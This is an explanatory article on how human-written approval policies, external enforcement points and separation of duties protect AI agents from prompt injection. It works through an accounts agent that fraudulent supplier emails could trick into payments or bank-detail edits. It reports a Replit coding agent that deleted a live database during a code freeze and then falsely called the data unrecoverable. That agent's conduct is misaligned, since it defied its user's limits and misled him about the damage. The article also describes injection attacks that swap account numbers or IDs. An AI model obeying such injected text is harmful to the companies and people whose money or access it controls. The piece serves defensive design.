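# Human-written approval policies for AI agents, and the risk that prompt injection alters them

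## How an AI agent's actions are permitted

An AI agent is a language model that works on a task by calling tools, which are ordinary programs such as an email client, a payment service or a command line. An agent's mistake can send money to the wrong place, delete files or give a stranger access to an account. Companies that build and use agents therefore give them an approval policy, a set of rules that determines whether an action is allowed, needs a person's consent or is blocked.

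An accounts agent at a small company might be able to read suppliers' emails, look up a supplier in the company's records, pay an invoice and edit a supplier's record. The first two actions only fetch information. Paying and editing are consequential actions, meaning that their effects are costly, hard to reverse or felt by others. Editing a record is consequential, even though it looks like clerical work, because the record holds the supplier's bank account number, and anyone who replaces that number with their own receives every later payment meant for the supplier.

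### The agent loop

The model in an AI agent requests actions, and the application around it carries them out. According to Anthropic's *How tool use works*, developer documentation for the company's Claude models, the application lists the available tools and the arguments each one takes. The model replies with either ordinary text or a structured request to use a tool, known as a tool call. The application runs the operation and returns the result to the model, and the cycle repeats until the model stops making tool calls. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes the same cycle for that company's models.

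Suppose a bookkeeper tells the accounts agent to pay this week's invoices. The model requests the contents of the inbox and then a vendor's record. Both are added to its context, which is all the text the model works from (standing instructions, conversation and tool results). It then requests a payment, giving an amount and an account number. This request is only text, and no money moves until a program that the model does not run acts on it. That program can check the request first. A program that checks every tool call this way is an enforcement point.

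Some designs make the check harder to apply. Anthropic runs certain tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the customer's application usually sees the call only after it has finished. *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) discusses a different difficulty with agents that operate a web browser. Their tool calls may be clicks and keystrokes, and rules at that level are brittle. A rule can check the vendor and the amount in a request to pay a named vendor 300 dollars, but it has little to check in a request to click at a certain spot on the screen.

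### Why the model cannot keep instructions apart from data

The bookkeeper's instruction and the supplier's email reach the model in the same form. David C explains in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* (UK National Cyber Security Centre, December 2025) that a language model makes no internal distinction between data and instructions. It predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) from all the text so far. If some of that text came from an outsider and reads like a command, the model may act on it. In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in content an agent reads, and the model treats it as an instruction. To attack the accounts agent, someone needs only the address for invoices and no access to the company's systems.

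Security engineers have faced a similar problem in databases. For years, attackers could type commands into a web form and have the database run them. Engineers solved this with parameterised queries, which set the command first and guarantee that the database never interprets the user's input as part of it. David C argues that no such fix exists for language models and that one may never come. Training a model to prioritise its real instructions, or marking which passages are data, makes attacks less likely to succeed, but both methods impose a distinction between instructions and data that the underlying technology lacks.

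A further difficulty is that people want agents to follow some of the instructions they come across. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of an agent asked to summarise a software issue. It finds that the issue depends on another one and summarises both, which is helpful. Likewise, an accounts agent should use a corrected invoice when a supplier writes that it replaces last week's. Christodorescu and colleagues distinguish such cases from attacks by where the new instruction came from and how far it changes the task. Current agents have poor means of establishing where an instruction came from.

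*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 participants made 272,000 prompt injection attempts against 13 leading models. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded. Every model was vulnerable, with success rates ranging from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Attacks succeed less often against newer models. According to The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection*, Anthropic measured no successful attacks on Claude Opus 5 across 129 browser scenarios. On a more general test by the security firm Gray Swan, attackers who had 15 attempts succeeded 2.0% of the time against Opus 5 and 5.5% of the time against the earlier Opus 4.8.

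That is real progress, though the zero comes from a developer testing its own model in its own software. A 2% failure rate would also be hard to justify for payments, because a fraudster can send another email at no cost. Christodorescu and colleagues make the general point that an attacker can exploit the 1% of cases when a 99% reliable guard fails.

David C advises assuming that the model can be confused and limiting what a confused model can do, with safeguards that do not themselves depend on a model. He likes one simple version of this, from an online exchange between the developers Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista, in which a model has only a party's privileges while it processes that party's text. This suits an agent that summarises newsletters, but not the accounts agent, whose job is to spend the company's money in response to emails from outsiders. Taking away its payment tool whenever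 it opens an email would make it safe but unable to do that job, so something has to judge individual payments.

### Allow, ask or deny

Nearly every scheme for judging tool calls leads to one of the same few outcomes, such as blocking the call or asking the user to confirm it. Willison (2025), in *An Introduction to Google’s Approach to AI Agent Security*, quotes a paper by Google's Santiago Díaz, Christoph Kern and Kara Olive with an example similar to the accounts agent. A policy engine intercepts each purchase request. It blocks purchases above 500 dollars and asks the user to confirm those between 100 and 500. Cheaper purchases presumably go through without confirmation.

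The coding agents that software developers use every day work the same way. Anthropic's Claude Code has allow, ask and deny rules. It checks the deny rules first, then the ask rules, then the allow rules, and applies the first match, even if a later rule is more specific. OpenAI's Codex agent, according to its *Rules* documentation, has "allow", "prompt" and "forbidden" rules, and applies the strictest one that matches. If the accounts agent's policy followed this order, a rule against paying any account abroad would override a rule allowing payments to one foreign supplier. That can annoy people, but it prevents a careless allow rule from creating an exception to a prohibition. A policy with default deny refuses any action that no rule mentions, while a more permissive one asks for approval.

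The allow and deny outcomes come from a rule that somebody wrote in advance for a whole class of actions. The ask outcome requires an approval, which is consent to one action at the moment the agent wants to take it. The rule's author has time to think but cannot foresee every case, while the approver sees the actual case but is usually in the middle of doing something else. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem* (Wang, Li and Tian, 2026) examined 21 production systems as of April 2026 and found that 14 let users specify policies and 15 asked for approval at run time, so at least eight did both. Sixteen let users set boundaries, such as which folders the agent may open. Teaching slides from UT Austin treat the boundary and the approval as two separate questions, what the agent can touch and when it must ask.

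An approval can easily become a lasting rule. Some of Claude Code's permission prompts offer "Yes, and don't ask again", and choosing this for a shell command saves a rule that applies to future sessions. Codex similarly writes to a rules file when a user adds a command to its allow list. A user who meant to approve one request has then approved all later requests of that kind. If a bookkeeper using the accounts agent clicked "always allow" for a 90-dollar invoice, the permission might also cover a 9,000-dollar one, unless the saved rule included a limit.

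### In-band and out-of-band

Telephone networks once had the same problem with mixed channels. Schneier (2024), in *LLMs’ Data-Control Path Insecurity*, recalls that in the 1960s a caller could make free calls from an AT&T pay phone by playing a 2,600-hertz tone into it, because the network carried control signals and voices on the same path. AT&T changed the tones and tried to keep them secret, but this helped only for a while. The lasting fix was SS7, a 1980s standard that moved the control signals to a separate channel, which tones played into a phone could not reach.

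Schneier is pessimistic about language models because nobody knows how to make the same separation inside one. But an approval policy can be kept outside the model. Its rules are in-band when they are in the agent's own context, meaning its conversation or files it can write to. They are out-of-band when people store and change them through a channel that the agent can neither write to nor control. Approvals are also in-band or out-of-band, depending on the channel that carries the answer.

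Claude Code has both written guidance for the model and permission rules that the program enforces. Developers can put guidance in a plain-text file called CLAUDE.md, which the model reads along with its other input. According to Anthropic's documentation, this text shapes what the model tries to do but doesn't change what the program allows. The program applies permission rules regardless of what the model tries to do. Wang and colleagues say that relying on natural-language policy files is "no better than asking the agent to promise to behave".

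If a separate program enforces the rules but reads them from a file that the agent can edit, text that influences the agent could still lead it to change the rules.

### Where a payment decision can sit

A company might receive an email that appears to come from a paper supplier, with an invoice for $4,800 and a note that the supplier has changed banks. The email could be honest, it could be ordinary fraud, or it could contain hidden text aimed at the model. The company can put the decision about whether to pay in several places.

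The easiest way to restrict an agent's actions is to add a rule to its prompt, such as "Never pay into a changed account without checking." The model will probably follow the rule most of the time, but it reads a supplier's email in the same context, and the email may contain text that contradicts the rule.

With a rule file, a program makes the decision. Before each payment, it compares the account number in the tool call with the one in the vendor's record and refuses the payment if they differ. The wording of the email cannot change this comparison. But the agent can also edit vendor records, and if it "corrects" the record before paying, the numbers match and the payment goes through. The payment rule is therefore only as reliable as the rule on edits. More generally, Popa (2026) states in *AI Security Lecture 4*, from a university security course, that policies cannot prevent attacks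 that stay within what they allow.

The program could instead stop and ask a person, as the Google paper recommends for significant financial transactions and other critical or irreversible actions. A bookkeeper might know that the supplier has banked at the same branch for twenty years, or could phone the supplier to check. However, *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026) argues that an approval adds a second safeguard only if a compromised agent cannot produce it and if it states exactly what it approves. When the agent writes the description on the bookkeeper's screen, the bookkeeper approves that description, but the actual payment may be different.

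A second model could also answer approval requests. According to OpenAI's documentation, a Codex setting sends these requests either to the user or to an automatic reviewer. In Claude Code's "auto mode", a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. Such a reviewer does not get bored, and Popa expects it to be somewhat harder to fool than the working agent because it focuses only on security. In her version, the reviewer also sees the untrusted material, which helps it spot attacks that no rule anticipated but also exposes it to the injected text.

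### Who writes the rules, and who judges the action

Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, surveyed 21 proposed systems for letting users control an agent's permissions and tried out five commercial agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. The proposals commonly aimed for little work for the user, formally precise rules, and enforcement that does not depend on a model's judgement, but none fully achieved all three. The commercial agents tended either to prompt the user frequently or to rely on automatic review by a model that users could not inspect or much influence. ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode asked for explicit approval of every action covered by a permissions policy, and the researchers found no way to turn this off or consent in advance.

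Researchers disagree about how much models should decide what an agent may do. Wang and colleagues argue that people must remain involved in the decision, because only the user knows what the user wants and because an attacker who can fool one model may also fool the model that guards it. They add that no deployed system relies on a language model alone to decide whether an action is safe. That claim now needs some qualification, since Codex and Claude Code both offer a model as reviewer, although written rules still apply alongside it. Willison distrusts models both for reviewing actions and for setting permissions. He doubts that a model can adjust permissions well for each task, since injected text could influence the adjustment. Popa describes a remedy for this weakness in which the model that sets the permissions never receives untrusted content.

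People or models can permit an AI agent's actions, either by setting rules in advance or by judging each action as it comes up, which gives four possible approaches.

- People should write the rules in advance, and a program outside the model should apply them to every tool call.
- People should approve each consequential action at the moment the agent requests it.
- A model should write the rules afresh for each task, fitting the agent's permissions to what the user asked for.
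- A model should approve or refuse each action, following criteria that people have written down.

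## Rules written by people and enforced outside the agent

When people write the rules in advance and a separate program applies them, an attacker cannot use persuasion to change the program's decision. A program that compares a 4,800-dollar payment with a 500-dollar limit reaches the same result however persuasive an email is. An auditor can also find out what the agent could have paid last March by reading the rules in force then, rather than guessing how a model would have reacted to a particular email.

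Instructions addressed to the model do not guarantee compliance, even when nobody is attacking it. *Authorization you build*, a set of lecture slides from UT Austin, describes how a coding agent on the Replit platform erased a live database in July 2025, although its user had repeatedly told it that the code was frozen. The agent deleted records for about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, then wrongly told the user that the data was unrecoverable. It had working credentials for the live database, and the freeze existed only as text in its context. The slides propose a policy check in code that rejects the request.

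### The reference monitor

The idea of a separate checking program dates back to at least the early 1970s, when the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer. It worried that a malicious user with a legitimate account could write programs to get at everyone else's data. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) set out an expert panel's solution, the reference monitor. Whenever a program tries to use data, a device or another program, the monitor checks the attempt against a list of what that user may do. The list can be a grid, with users and programs down the side, files and devices across the top, and permitted operations such as "read" or "write" in the cells.

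An agent that has read a malicious email is in much the same position as the Air Force's malicious user. It has a valid account, and the company wants it to use the company's tools, so the company has to check what the agent does with its access rather than lock it out.

Anderson required that the checking mechanism be tamper-proof, run every time, and be small enough for people to analyse and test completely. He applied these requirements to a Honeywell computer of the day. Its hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but programs depended on the operating system for input and output, and most of the operating system ran with that check switched off. The whole operating system could not serve as the checking mechanism either, because its 200,000 to 300,000 instructions were too many for anyone to analyse fully, and testers had broken into it several times.

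The same requirements rule out some designs for agents. If the accounts agent can edit the file that holds its payment rules, it can tamper with the check. If it can also log in to the bank's website through a browser, it can bypass a check on the payment tool. A language model is a poor choice for the checking mechanism because, as Christodorescu and colleagues note, nobody can prove that it will always enforce a policy correctly.

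*The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, which Saltzer and Schroeder published in 1975, three years after Anderson's report, sets out design principles that security engineers still use. It recommends keeping the protection mechanism simple and small, checking every access, and denying access unless someone has granted it. Its glossary defines a "prescript" as a rule that someone must follow before getting access and that leaves room for human judgement about whether the access is needed. The "ask" outcome in an agent's policy is a prescript.

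Recent guidance for companies applies these principles to agents. Gee Rittenhouse of AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, and Eric Johnson of the SANS Institute, a security training organisation, wrote it with three AWS specialists as a chapter of a 2026 e-book. "The model is never the control," they write, as quoted in Help Net Security's *Your AI agent’s system prompt is not a security control*. They consider default deny on tool calls, a rule that blocks unlisted actions, the most critical architectural pattern for securing agents. This rule works from the first day, whereas the chapter advises collecting at least 30 days of data on an agent's normal behaviour before tuning alarms for abnormal behaviour.

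AWS has a commercial interest here because it sells a service that enforces such rules, and SANS Institute's *SEC536*, a page describing the e-book and its accompanying talks, labels the AWS session as sponsored by AWS. But the case for an external check rests on Anderson's reasoning, so it doesn't require trust in AWS. AWS also takes a less absolute position than the slogan suggests. In *Four security principles for agentic AI systems*, a summary of its advice to the US standards agency NIST, it calls fixed external controls the starting point and expects that specialised AI agents might replace some of them over time. It expects some fixed limits to remain for the foreseeable future, because certain actions would have unacceptable consequences however well an agent had performed.

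### What a rule contains

A complete rule for an agent has up to seven parts. Rules that simply allow or deny an action need no approver.

| Part | Example for the accounts agent |
|---|---|
| Who acts | The accounts agent, working for the bookkeeper |
| Tool | Pay an invoice |
| Conditions on arguments | The amount is over 500 dollars |
| Context | The vendor list, and the total already paid this month |
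| Outcome | Ask |
| Named approver | The bookkeeper |
| Expiry | Approval lapses after 15 minutes |

The model writes the arguments of a tool call, so an attacker who influences the model can influence them too. Context consists of facts that the checking program gets from somewhere else. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* describes a shop whose agent may give bulk discounts to platinum customers ordering at least 50 items. The customer's tier comes from a login token that the model cannot alter, while the quantity comes from the model's request. A rule can safely restrict an argument, for example by refusing any quantity below 50, but it should not accept an argument as proof of anything. If the payment tool had a "manager approved" field, a misled model could fill it in.

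Restricting which tools an agent uses, and in what order, does not control the values it passes to them. In *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL, a defence in which one model plans the tool calls before the agent reads any outside content. In their scenario, a homeowner asks the agent to give his daughter access to the front door and tells it that her ID is in a recent message. The agent followed the correct plan, but text planted in the message replaced her ID with the attacker's, so the agent gave the attacker access. A rule could have blocked this attack by checking the ID against a list of family members that only the homeowner can edit.

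Before applying such a rule, the program has to establish that the request makes sense. In UT Austin's slides, the program separately checks that it can interpret the request's fields, that the people or objects named in them exist, that the policy lets this agent take the action, and that a person has approved this exact effect where the policy requires it. A request to pay vendor 218 might pass the first check and fail the second because there is no vendor 218.

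The approver should be a particular person or role, whom the program identifies through a login. Otherwise, "ask someone" could mean accepting a reply from whoever is in the conversation. An approval should also expire, because circumstances change. For example, another employee might pay the same invoice between approval and payment. In UT Austin's example, an approval lasts 15 minutes and can be used only once, and the program rechecks the relevant facts just before acting. Rules can also expire, which suits an exception for a single building project.

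### When no rule applies, or two rules conflict

With default deny, the policy's author only has to list what the agent's job requires. Strands Agents' *Cedar Authorization*, documentation for a toolkit for building agents, gives an example in which an agent has a search tool and a tool that deletes records, and the only rule permits searching. When the user asks the agent to search for quarterly reports and then delete record 42, the search runs and the program blocks the deletion, even though no rule specifically forbids it. If the policy allowed everything by default, its author would have to think of each harmful action in advance, and the agent could use every new tool until someone restricted it.

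When rules conflict, AWS, like Anthropic and OpenAI, gives prohibitions priority. In its example, a shop has one rule permitting refunds below 500 dollars and another forbidding refunds more than 90 days after the order. A 300-dollar refund after 100 days matches both rules, so the program refuses it. A 700-dollar refund after ten days matches neither, and the program refuses it by default. The sequence in which the program reads the rules doesn't affect the result.

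Sometimes the program cannot reach a decision, perhaps because the vendor database is offline or the approver is on holiday. UT Austin advises stopping the action and never treating an approver's absence as approval. Paying an invoice late is usually easier to fix than paying a criminal.

### Sorting actions by their consequences

Writing a separate rule for every possible action would be tedious, so policy writers can first group actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could undo them. UT Austin's slides have five groups, each with a default level of control. The last column applies these groups to the accounts agent.

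| Group | Default control | Accounts agent |
|---|---|---|
| Observing | Automatic, with limited credentials | Reading the vendor list |
| Local and reversible | Automatic, with a record of changes and a way to clean up | Editing its own draft payment schedule |
| Shared and reversible | Notify people | Putting an invoice on hold |
| External and consequential | A person approves the exact action | Paying an invoice |
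| Irreversible or destructive | Two people, or a special emergency procedure | Deleting the payment history |

An action's group depends on its effect, not on how simple the operation is. The bookkeeper can undo a change of bank details by retyping the old number, but that does not recover money already paid to the wrong account.

Applied strictly, these defaults would send every payment to the bookkeeper, even a 12-dollar bill for stamps. AWS advises reserving human approval for actions with serious consequences, because reviewers who get too many requests start approving them by reflex. A company can therefore let small payments through without approval and accept a small, known risk. The SANS and AWS guidance also lets low-impact actions run unattended when confidence is high, but sends high-impact ones to a person regardless of confidence. This is sensible because a model that has mistaken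 a fake invoice for a real one may give the payment a high confidence score.

### Why limits must count totals

A limit on each payment does not limit the total loss. If the agent may pay up to 500 dollars at a time, a dishonest supplier can still collect 4,800 dollars by sending fifteen invoices for 320 dollars each. The policy therefore also needs a monthly limit on what the agent pays any one supplier, and a daily limit on what it pays all suppliers together, in case someone spreads the invoices across several suppliers.

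The program has to take these totals from payment records that the agent cannot edit. It also has to count payments that it has allowed but the bank has not yet completed. Otherwise two requests arriving in the same second could each appear to fit under the limit but together exceed it. If the company runs three agents, they need to share one total, or the real limit will be three times the written one.

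The same reasoning applies to other actions. Sending one customer's details to a delivery firm is routine, but sending ten thousand customers' details is a data breach. The SANS and AWS guidance recommends circuit breakers, which suspend an agent as soon as it crosses a set threshold, without waiting for a person to confirm.

### Cedar and Open Policy Agent

A company could write all these checks in an ordinary programming language. AWS's objection is that checks scattered across many tools become difficult to audit, and that general-purpose languages are too expressive to analyse reliably. It developed Cedar, an open-source language used only for authorisation rules. According to Xebia's *Cedar policies for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Gateway*, each Cedar rule either permits or forbids something. It specifies who is making the request, which action they want and which resource it concerns,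 and it can add conditions on the inputs or on the user. A rule for small payments might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal == Agent::"accounts",
  action == Action::"pay_invoice",
  resource
)
when {
  context.accountNumber == context.accountOnVendorList &&
  context.amount <= 500 &&
  context.paidThisMonth + context.amount <= 1500
};
```

The surrounding program has to calculate "paidThisMonth" and supply it to Cedar, because the language has no loops and stores nothing between requests. These limits also mean that checks finish quickly and that the same request with the same facts always gets the same answer.

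These restrictions also let software analyse the rules mathematically. A companion tool, Cedar Analysis, translates rules into formulas and can determine whether a revised policy permits any request that the old one refused. The analysis covers all possible requests, which trial and error could not, but it cannot determine whether the author wanted the change.

AWS uses Cedar in AgentCore Gateway, a service that sits between an agent and its tools. The gateway checks each call against the policy and leaves any tool the policy would always forbid off the list the model receives. If the agent can reach a tool without going through the gateway, those calls go unchecked, and the design fails Anderson's requirement that the check run every time.

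Cedar returns only "allow" or "deny", so a company that wants an "ask" outcome has to build it outside Cedar. For example, the program could check for a valid approval from the bookkeeper and pass the result to Cedar as a fact, and a rule could permit larger payments only when that fact is true.

The SANS and AWS guidance also names Open Policy Agent, an open-source program that contains no AI despite its name. An application sends it structured data about a request, and it evaluates rules written in a language called Rego. The answer can also be structured data, so a policy can return "ask" together with the name of the approver. This flexibility means that policy writers have to add default deny and the priority of prohibitions themselves, whereas Cedar has both built in. Open Policy Agent only returns an answer, so the application still has to block the action.

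### A policy for the accounts agent

The parts described so far fit into a short policy, written here in pseudocode that a bookkeeper could read and a programmer could translate into Cedar or Rego.

```
An ORDINARY INVOICE is one where
    the payee is on the vendor list, and
    the account number matches the vendor list, and
    the company has not already paid it.
```

ALLOW  the accounts agent to read the inbox and the vendor list.

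ALLOW  the accounts agent to pay an ordinary invoice.

The agent must ask the bookkeeper before paying an ordinary invoice if the amount is over $500, or if the payment would take the vendor's 30-day total over $1,500 or the day's total for all vendors over $3,000. Each approval covers one payment and expires after 15 minutes.

DENY   the accounts agent any change to a vendor's bank details.

If rules conflict:    DENY beats ASK, and ASK beats ALLOW.
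If no rule matches:   DENY, and notify the bookkeeper.
```

In one case, the agent requests a 320-dollar payment to a listed vendor. The account number matches, the invoice is unpaid, and the company has paid this vendor nothing else in the past 30 days. The program allows the payment and adds 320 dollars to both totals. Three more invoices for the same amount would also go through, bringing the vendor's total to 1,280 dollars. A fifth would bring it to 1,600, so the program would refer it to the bookkeeper. The supplier with fifteen invoices therefore gets at most 1,280 dollars before a person checks.

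The agent requests a 4,800-dollar payment to the paper supplier. If the request uses the account number on the vendor list, it is an ordinary invoice above the 500-dollar limit. Both the "allow" rule and the "ask" rule match, and "ask" takes priority, so the bookkeeper sees the payee, the amount and the account number. If she approves, the program checks the facts again and pays. If the agent instead used a new account number from the supplier's email, the invoice would no longer count as ordinary, so no rule would match, and the program would refuse the payment and notify her.

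A courier firm that the company hired last week sends its first bill, for 90 dollars. The firm is not on the vendor list, so the program refuses the payment even though the amount is small. The agent cannot add the firm to the list, because no rule allows it to. The bookkeeper confirms that the firm is genuine and adds it through her own login, and the agent can then pay. The policy that stops dishonest bills from unknown senders has also delayed this honest one.

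The "deny" rule blocks the request to change bank details. Default deny would have blocked it anyway, but the explicit rule would still protect the bank details if someone later made the mistake of letting the agent edit vendor records so that it could correct phone numbers. The bookkeeper can call the supplier on a number she already has and make the change herself.

A listed vendor could still send a 320-dollar invoice for paper it never delivered, and the policy would allow the payment. To catch this, the company would have to require the invoice to match an order and a delivery note, both from records that the agent cannot edit. A stricter spending limit alone would reduce the loss but could not distinguish a false invoice from a real one.

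### SEAgent's four policies

Ji and colleagues built a system called SEAgent, whose rules concern the path that information has taken. For each user request, SEAgent draws a graph of which tools, databases and agents have passed information to one another. Every tool has labels stating, among other things, whether it reads, writes or executes something, how sensitive its action is, and whether its output comes from a source that someone has verified. A rule names an outcome, a path through the graph and a condition on the labels. The researchers tested four rules, all with the outcome "deny":

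- After a tool has returned unverified outside content, the agent may not use a tool of moderate or high sensitivity that writes or executes something.
- After a tool has read highly sensitive personal data, the agent may not send email.
- After a document database has supplied unverified content, the agent may not use any tool above low sensitivity.
- An unverified agent may not use a tool above low sensitivity, either directly or by getting another agent to do it.

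On AgentDojo, a benchmark that simulates banking, travel, workplace chat and office tasks, attacks succeeded 39.14% of the time against an unprotected agent. They succeeded 0.82% of the time against IsolateGPT, an earlier defence that keeps tools apart, and never against SEAgent. SEAgent also stopped every attack on a second benchmark, InjecAgent. These included attacks through poisoned databases, which had succeeded against the unprotected agent roughly 50% to 80% of the time. Checking the rules took less than six milliseconds on average.

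The researchers measured SEAgent's false alarms on API-Bank, a set of ordinary tasks. It raised none on tasks that involved one or two tools and two on tasks that involved three or more, a rate of 5.13%. In both cases, the agent had consulted Wikipedia before recording health data or booking an appointment. The researchers suggest labelling Wikipedia as trusted. That would prevent these false alarms, but anyone can edit Wikipedia, so it would also let attackers use it for the attacks the rule was meant to block.

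SEAgent's first policy would work less well for the accounts agent. A supplier's email is unverified outside content and a payment is a sensitive action, so the policy would block every payment the agent tried to make after reading its inbox. This would stop every attack, but it would also stop the agent from paying invoices. The company would have to change "deny" to "ask" or write an exception for ordinary invoices. SEAgent's AgentDojo results include the number of successful attacks but not the number of legitimate tasks the rules blocked, so they can't be used to estimate how often an agent with this kind of job would have this problem.

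Anderson warned in 1972 that failing to break into a system does not show that it is secure. Written rules support a better argument for security than a count of failed attacks, because a reader can work out which paths they block. That argument still depends on tools being labeled correctly. For API-Bank, OpenAI's o1 model proposed the labels and people checked them. If both mislabeled a dangerous tool as harmless, SEAgent would let the agent use it, because SEAgent allows any action that no policy matches. A default-deny system would at least have required someone to permit the tool.

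SEAgent also settles conflicts between policies differently from Cedar, by applying the most specific matching policy first. A user who answers a prompt with "Always allow this pattern" creates a very specific permission, which takes priority over a general prohibition. One hurried answer can therefore allow actions that the policy's author meant to prohibit.

### Tasks that the author did not foresee

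An accounts department does similar work every week, so someone can write its rules in advance. Christodorescu and colleagues object that many agents have no fixed set of tasks. The developer of a phone app knows what the app does and can request permissions to match, and others can inspect its code to see whether it needs them, but a general-purpose agent's task depends on what its user asks for next. In their example, a user asks an agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where programmers track their work. The agent needs permission to write in that issue's comment box and nowhere else. If the user then asks for a summary, the agent needs to read the page but no longer needs to write anything.

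No one writing a policy beforehand could have known to list issue 745. A fixed policy would therefore have to let the agent comment on every issue or on none, which would either grant more permission than the task requires or prevent the task. Researchers have responded with systems such as Conseca, in which a model writes a policy for each task.

Defenders of fixed rules can reply that the person writing them doesn't need to foresee every task, only to decide what the agent may do without asking. Anything else goes to a person, as the courier's bill did. AWS describes a way to reduce the number of these requests over time. A company records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened afterwards. If the agent's recommendations for one kind of operation are consistently sound, the company can review those operations afterwards instead of approving them in advance,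 and it can restore advance approval if problems appear.

This reply works well when unforeseen cases are rare. A bookkeeper can deal with two new payees a week, but someone whose assistant does a different job every hour would be questioned constantly. It also doesn't address permissions that are too broad. If the policy lets the GitLab agent comment on any issue, text planted in issue 745 could make it post a comment when it is supposed to be writing a summary, and nobody would be asked about the comment because the policy allows it.

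Companies can reduce this problem by giving agents narrower jobs. The SANS and AWS guidance advises against letting one agent combine access to sensitive data, exposure to untrusted content and the ability to communicate externally. One GitLab agent could read and summarise issues without write permission, and another could post comments that the user has dictated. Each job would be predictable enough for a person to write its rules in advance, but the user would lose the convenience of a single assistant.

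## Who may write, change and retire a rule

Anyone who can change the 500-dollar limit in the accounts agent's policy can in effect approve a payment of any size, because they can raise the limit first. A company therefore has to decide who may change the policy and which changes need a second opinion. Expansions need the most care. These are changes that let the agent do at least one thing it could not do before, such as raising the limit to 900 dollars. A narrowing, such as lowering the limit to 300 dollars, adds no permitted action. Deleting a rule can be either. Deleting the line that requires the bookkeeper's consent above 500 dollars would be an expansion, because the policy's general permission to pay ordinary invoices would then cover a 4,800-dollar bill without that consent.

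### The possible authors

In a small company, the finance director might write rules for the whole organisation. She knows how much money the company can afford to lose and what its auditors expect, but not what arrived in this morning's inbox, so her rules work best as outer limits.

The developer who built the agent knows what its tools can do, for example that the tool for correcting a supplier's phone number can also change the supplier's bank details. But he doesn't know the company's suppliers, and he has a reason to ship permissive defaults because customers complain to him when the agent keeps stopping to ask for approval. The company can rely on him to describe the tools, but it should set the spending limits itself.

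The bookkeeper uses the agent every day and knows which suppliers are reliable. However, each refused payment takes up her time, while the company bears most of the cost of a fraudulent one. On a busy afternoon she might widen a rule just to finish her work.

With coding agents, rules can also come from a project's repository, the shared folder where programmers keep the project's files and their history. This is useful because the people who maintain a project know which commands its tests need. But a programmer who downloads a stranger's project also downloads the stranger's rules. According to Anthropic, Claude Code applies a repository's deny and ask rules right away, but applies its allow rules only after the user has marked the folder as trusted. This is sensible, because a stranger's allow rule could let the agent delete files, whereas a deny rule is usually just a nuisance. Before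 version 2.1.257, a project's settings file could also switch on a mode that skips permission prompts. Claude Code now ignores that setting in project files.

The agent can usefully suggest changes to the rules because it has the most detailed record of which calls the program refused. Codex, for instance, can suggest a rule that would cover similar commands, and OpenAI advises users to review the suggestion carefully before accepting it. An agent that reads outsiders' emails should not be able to apply its own suggestions, because one of those emails may have prompted them.

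### When the layers disagree

Several of these authors can write rules for the same agent if the program keeps their rules in layers. Usually, a lower layer may tighten a higher one but may not loosen it. For the accounts agent, this means the company's layer has to return an answer for every tool call, with "deny" as the default when no rule matches. The bookkeeper's layer returns an answer only when she has written a relevant rule. The program then takes the strictest answer, counting "deny" as stricter than "ask" and "ask" as stricter than "allow". Since the company's answer is always included, nothing the bookkeeper writes can make the result more permissive than the company's policy.

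| Request | Company's answer | Bookkeeper's answer | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay the paper supplier 4,800 dollars, into the listed account | Ask | Allow | Ask |
| Pay a listed printing firm 320 dollars | Allow | Ask | Ask |
| Pay an unlisted courier 90 dollars | Deny | Allow | Deny |
| Pay a listed stationery shop 60 dollars | Allow | No rule | Allow |

The bookkeeper might have created her "allow" rule for the paper supplier by clicking "always allow" on a small bill. If the most specific rule took priority, as in SEAgent, the program would now pay the supplier 4,800 dollars without anyone looking at the invoice. If the company's layer overrode hers, the program would ask about the paper supplier but would pay the printing firm automatically, although she had asked to check that firm's bills because it once overcharged her. If the program took the strictest answer, it would ask before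 paying either one.

The courier's bill shows why default deny belongs in the company's layer. The company has no rule about couriers, so if its layer didn't deny by default, the bookkeeper's "allow" would be the only rule that applied and the payment would go through. Because it does, she can't get the payment approved by writing a rule of her own.

If the strictest answer applies, anyone who can write in a lower layer can stop the agent from working, or make it ask so often that its user stops reading the questions. A company should therefore limit who can add prohibitions, although a wrong prohibition is easier to undo than a payment to a criminal.

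### Separation of duties

Adding a name to the vendor list has the same effect as adding a permission, even though the list is not formally part of the policy. Under the policy set out earlier, the bookkeeper adds vendors, changes their bank details and approves large payments, all through her own login. She could add a friend's company as a vendor and then approve its invoices.

Accountants used separation of duties long before computers. The computer scientist David Clark and the accountant David Wilson brought the practice into computer security in *A Comparison of Commercial and Military Computer Security Policies* (1987). They argued that military security was mostly about keeping secrets, while businesses cared more about preventing fraud and error. One of their examples is a purchase in which staff authorise the order, record the delivery, record the invoice and authorise payment.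 If a different person performs each step, a false purchase requires several people to conspire. Their most basic rule for separating duties is that someone who may create or certify a type of transaction may not also carry it out.

For the accounts agent, someone other than the bookkeeper, perhaps the office manager, should confirm new vendors and changes of bank details. The bookkeeper can propose a higher limit, but the finance director should decide, because the change would save the bookkeeper time. The agent carries out payments, so it should not approve payment rules or vendor entries. Changes that only restrict payments need less approval, so the bookkeeper should be able to suspend a suspicious vendor on her own.

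The agent also needs its own login. If it uses the bookkeeper's account, the program cannot distinguish its edits from hers, so a rule that only she may change something does not restrict the agent. A second agent should not count as the second person, because the same text could mislead both agents.

Some companies are too small to separate every step. If one person does all the bookkeeping, the owner can read a monthly list of new vendors and changed account numbers. This won't stop the first false payment, but it makes a long-running fraud much harder to hide.

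### Managed settings in Claude Code

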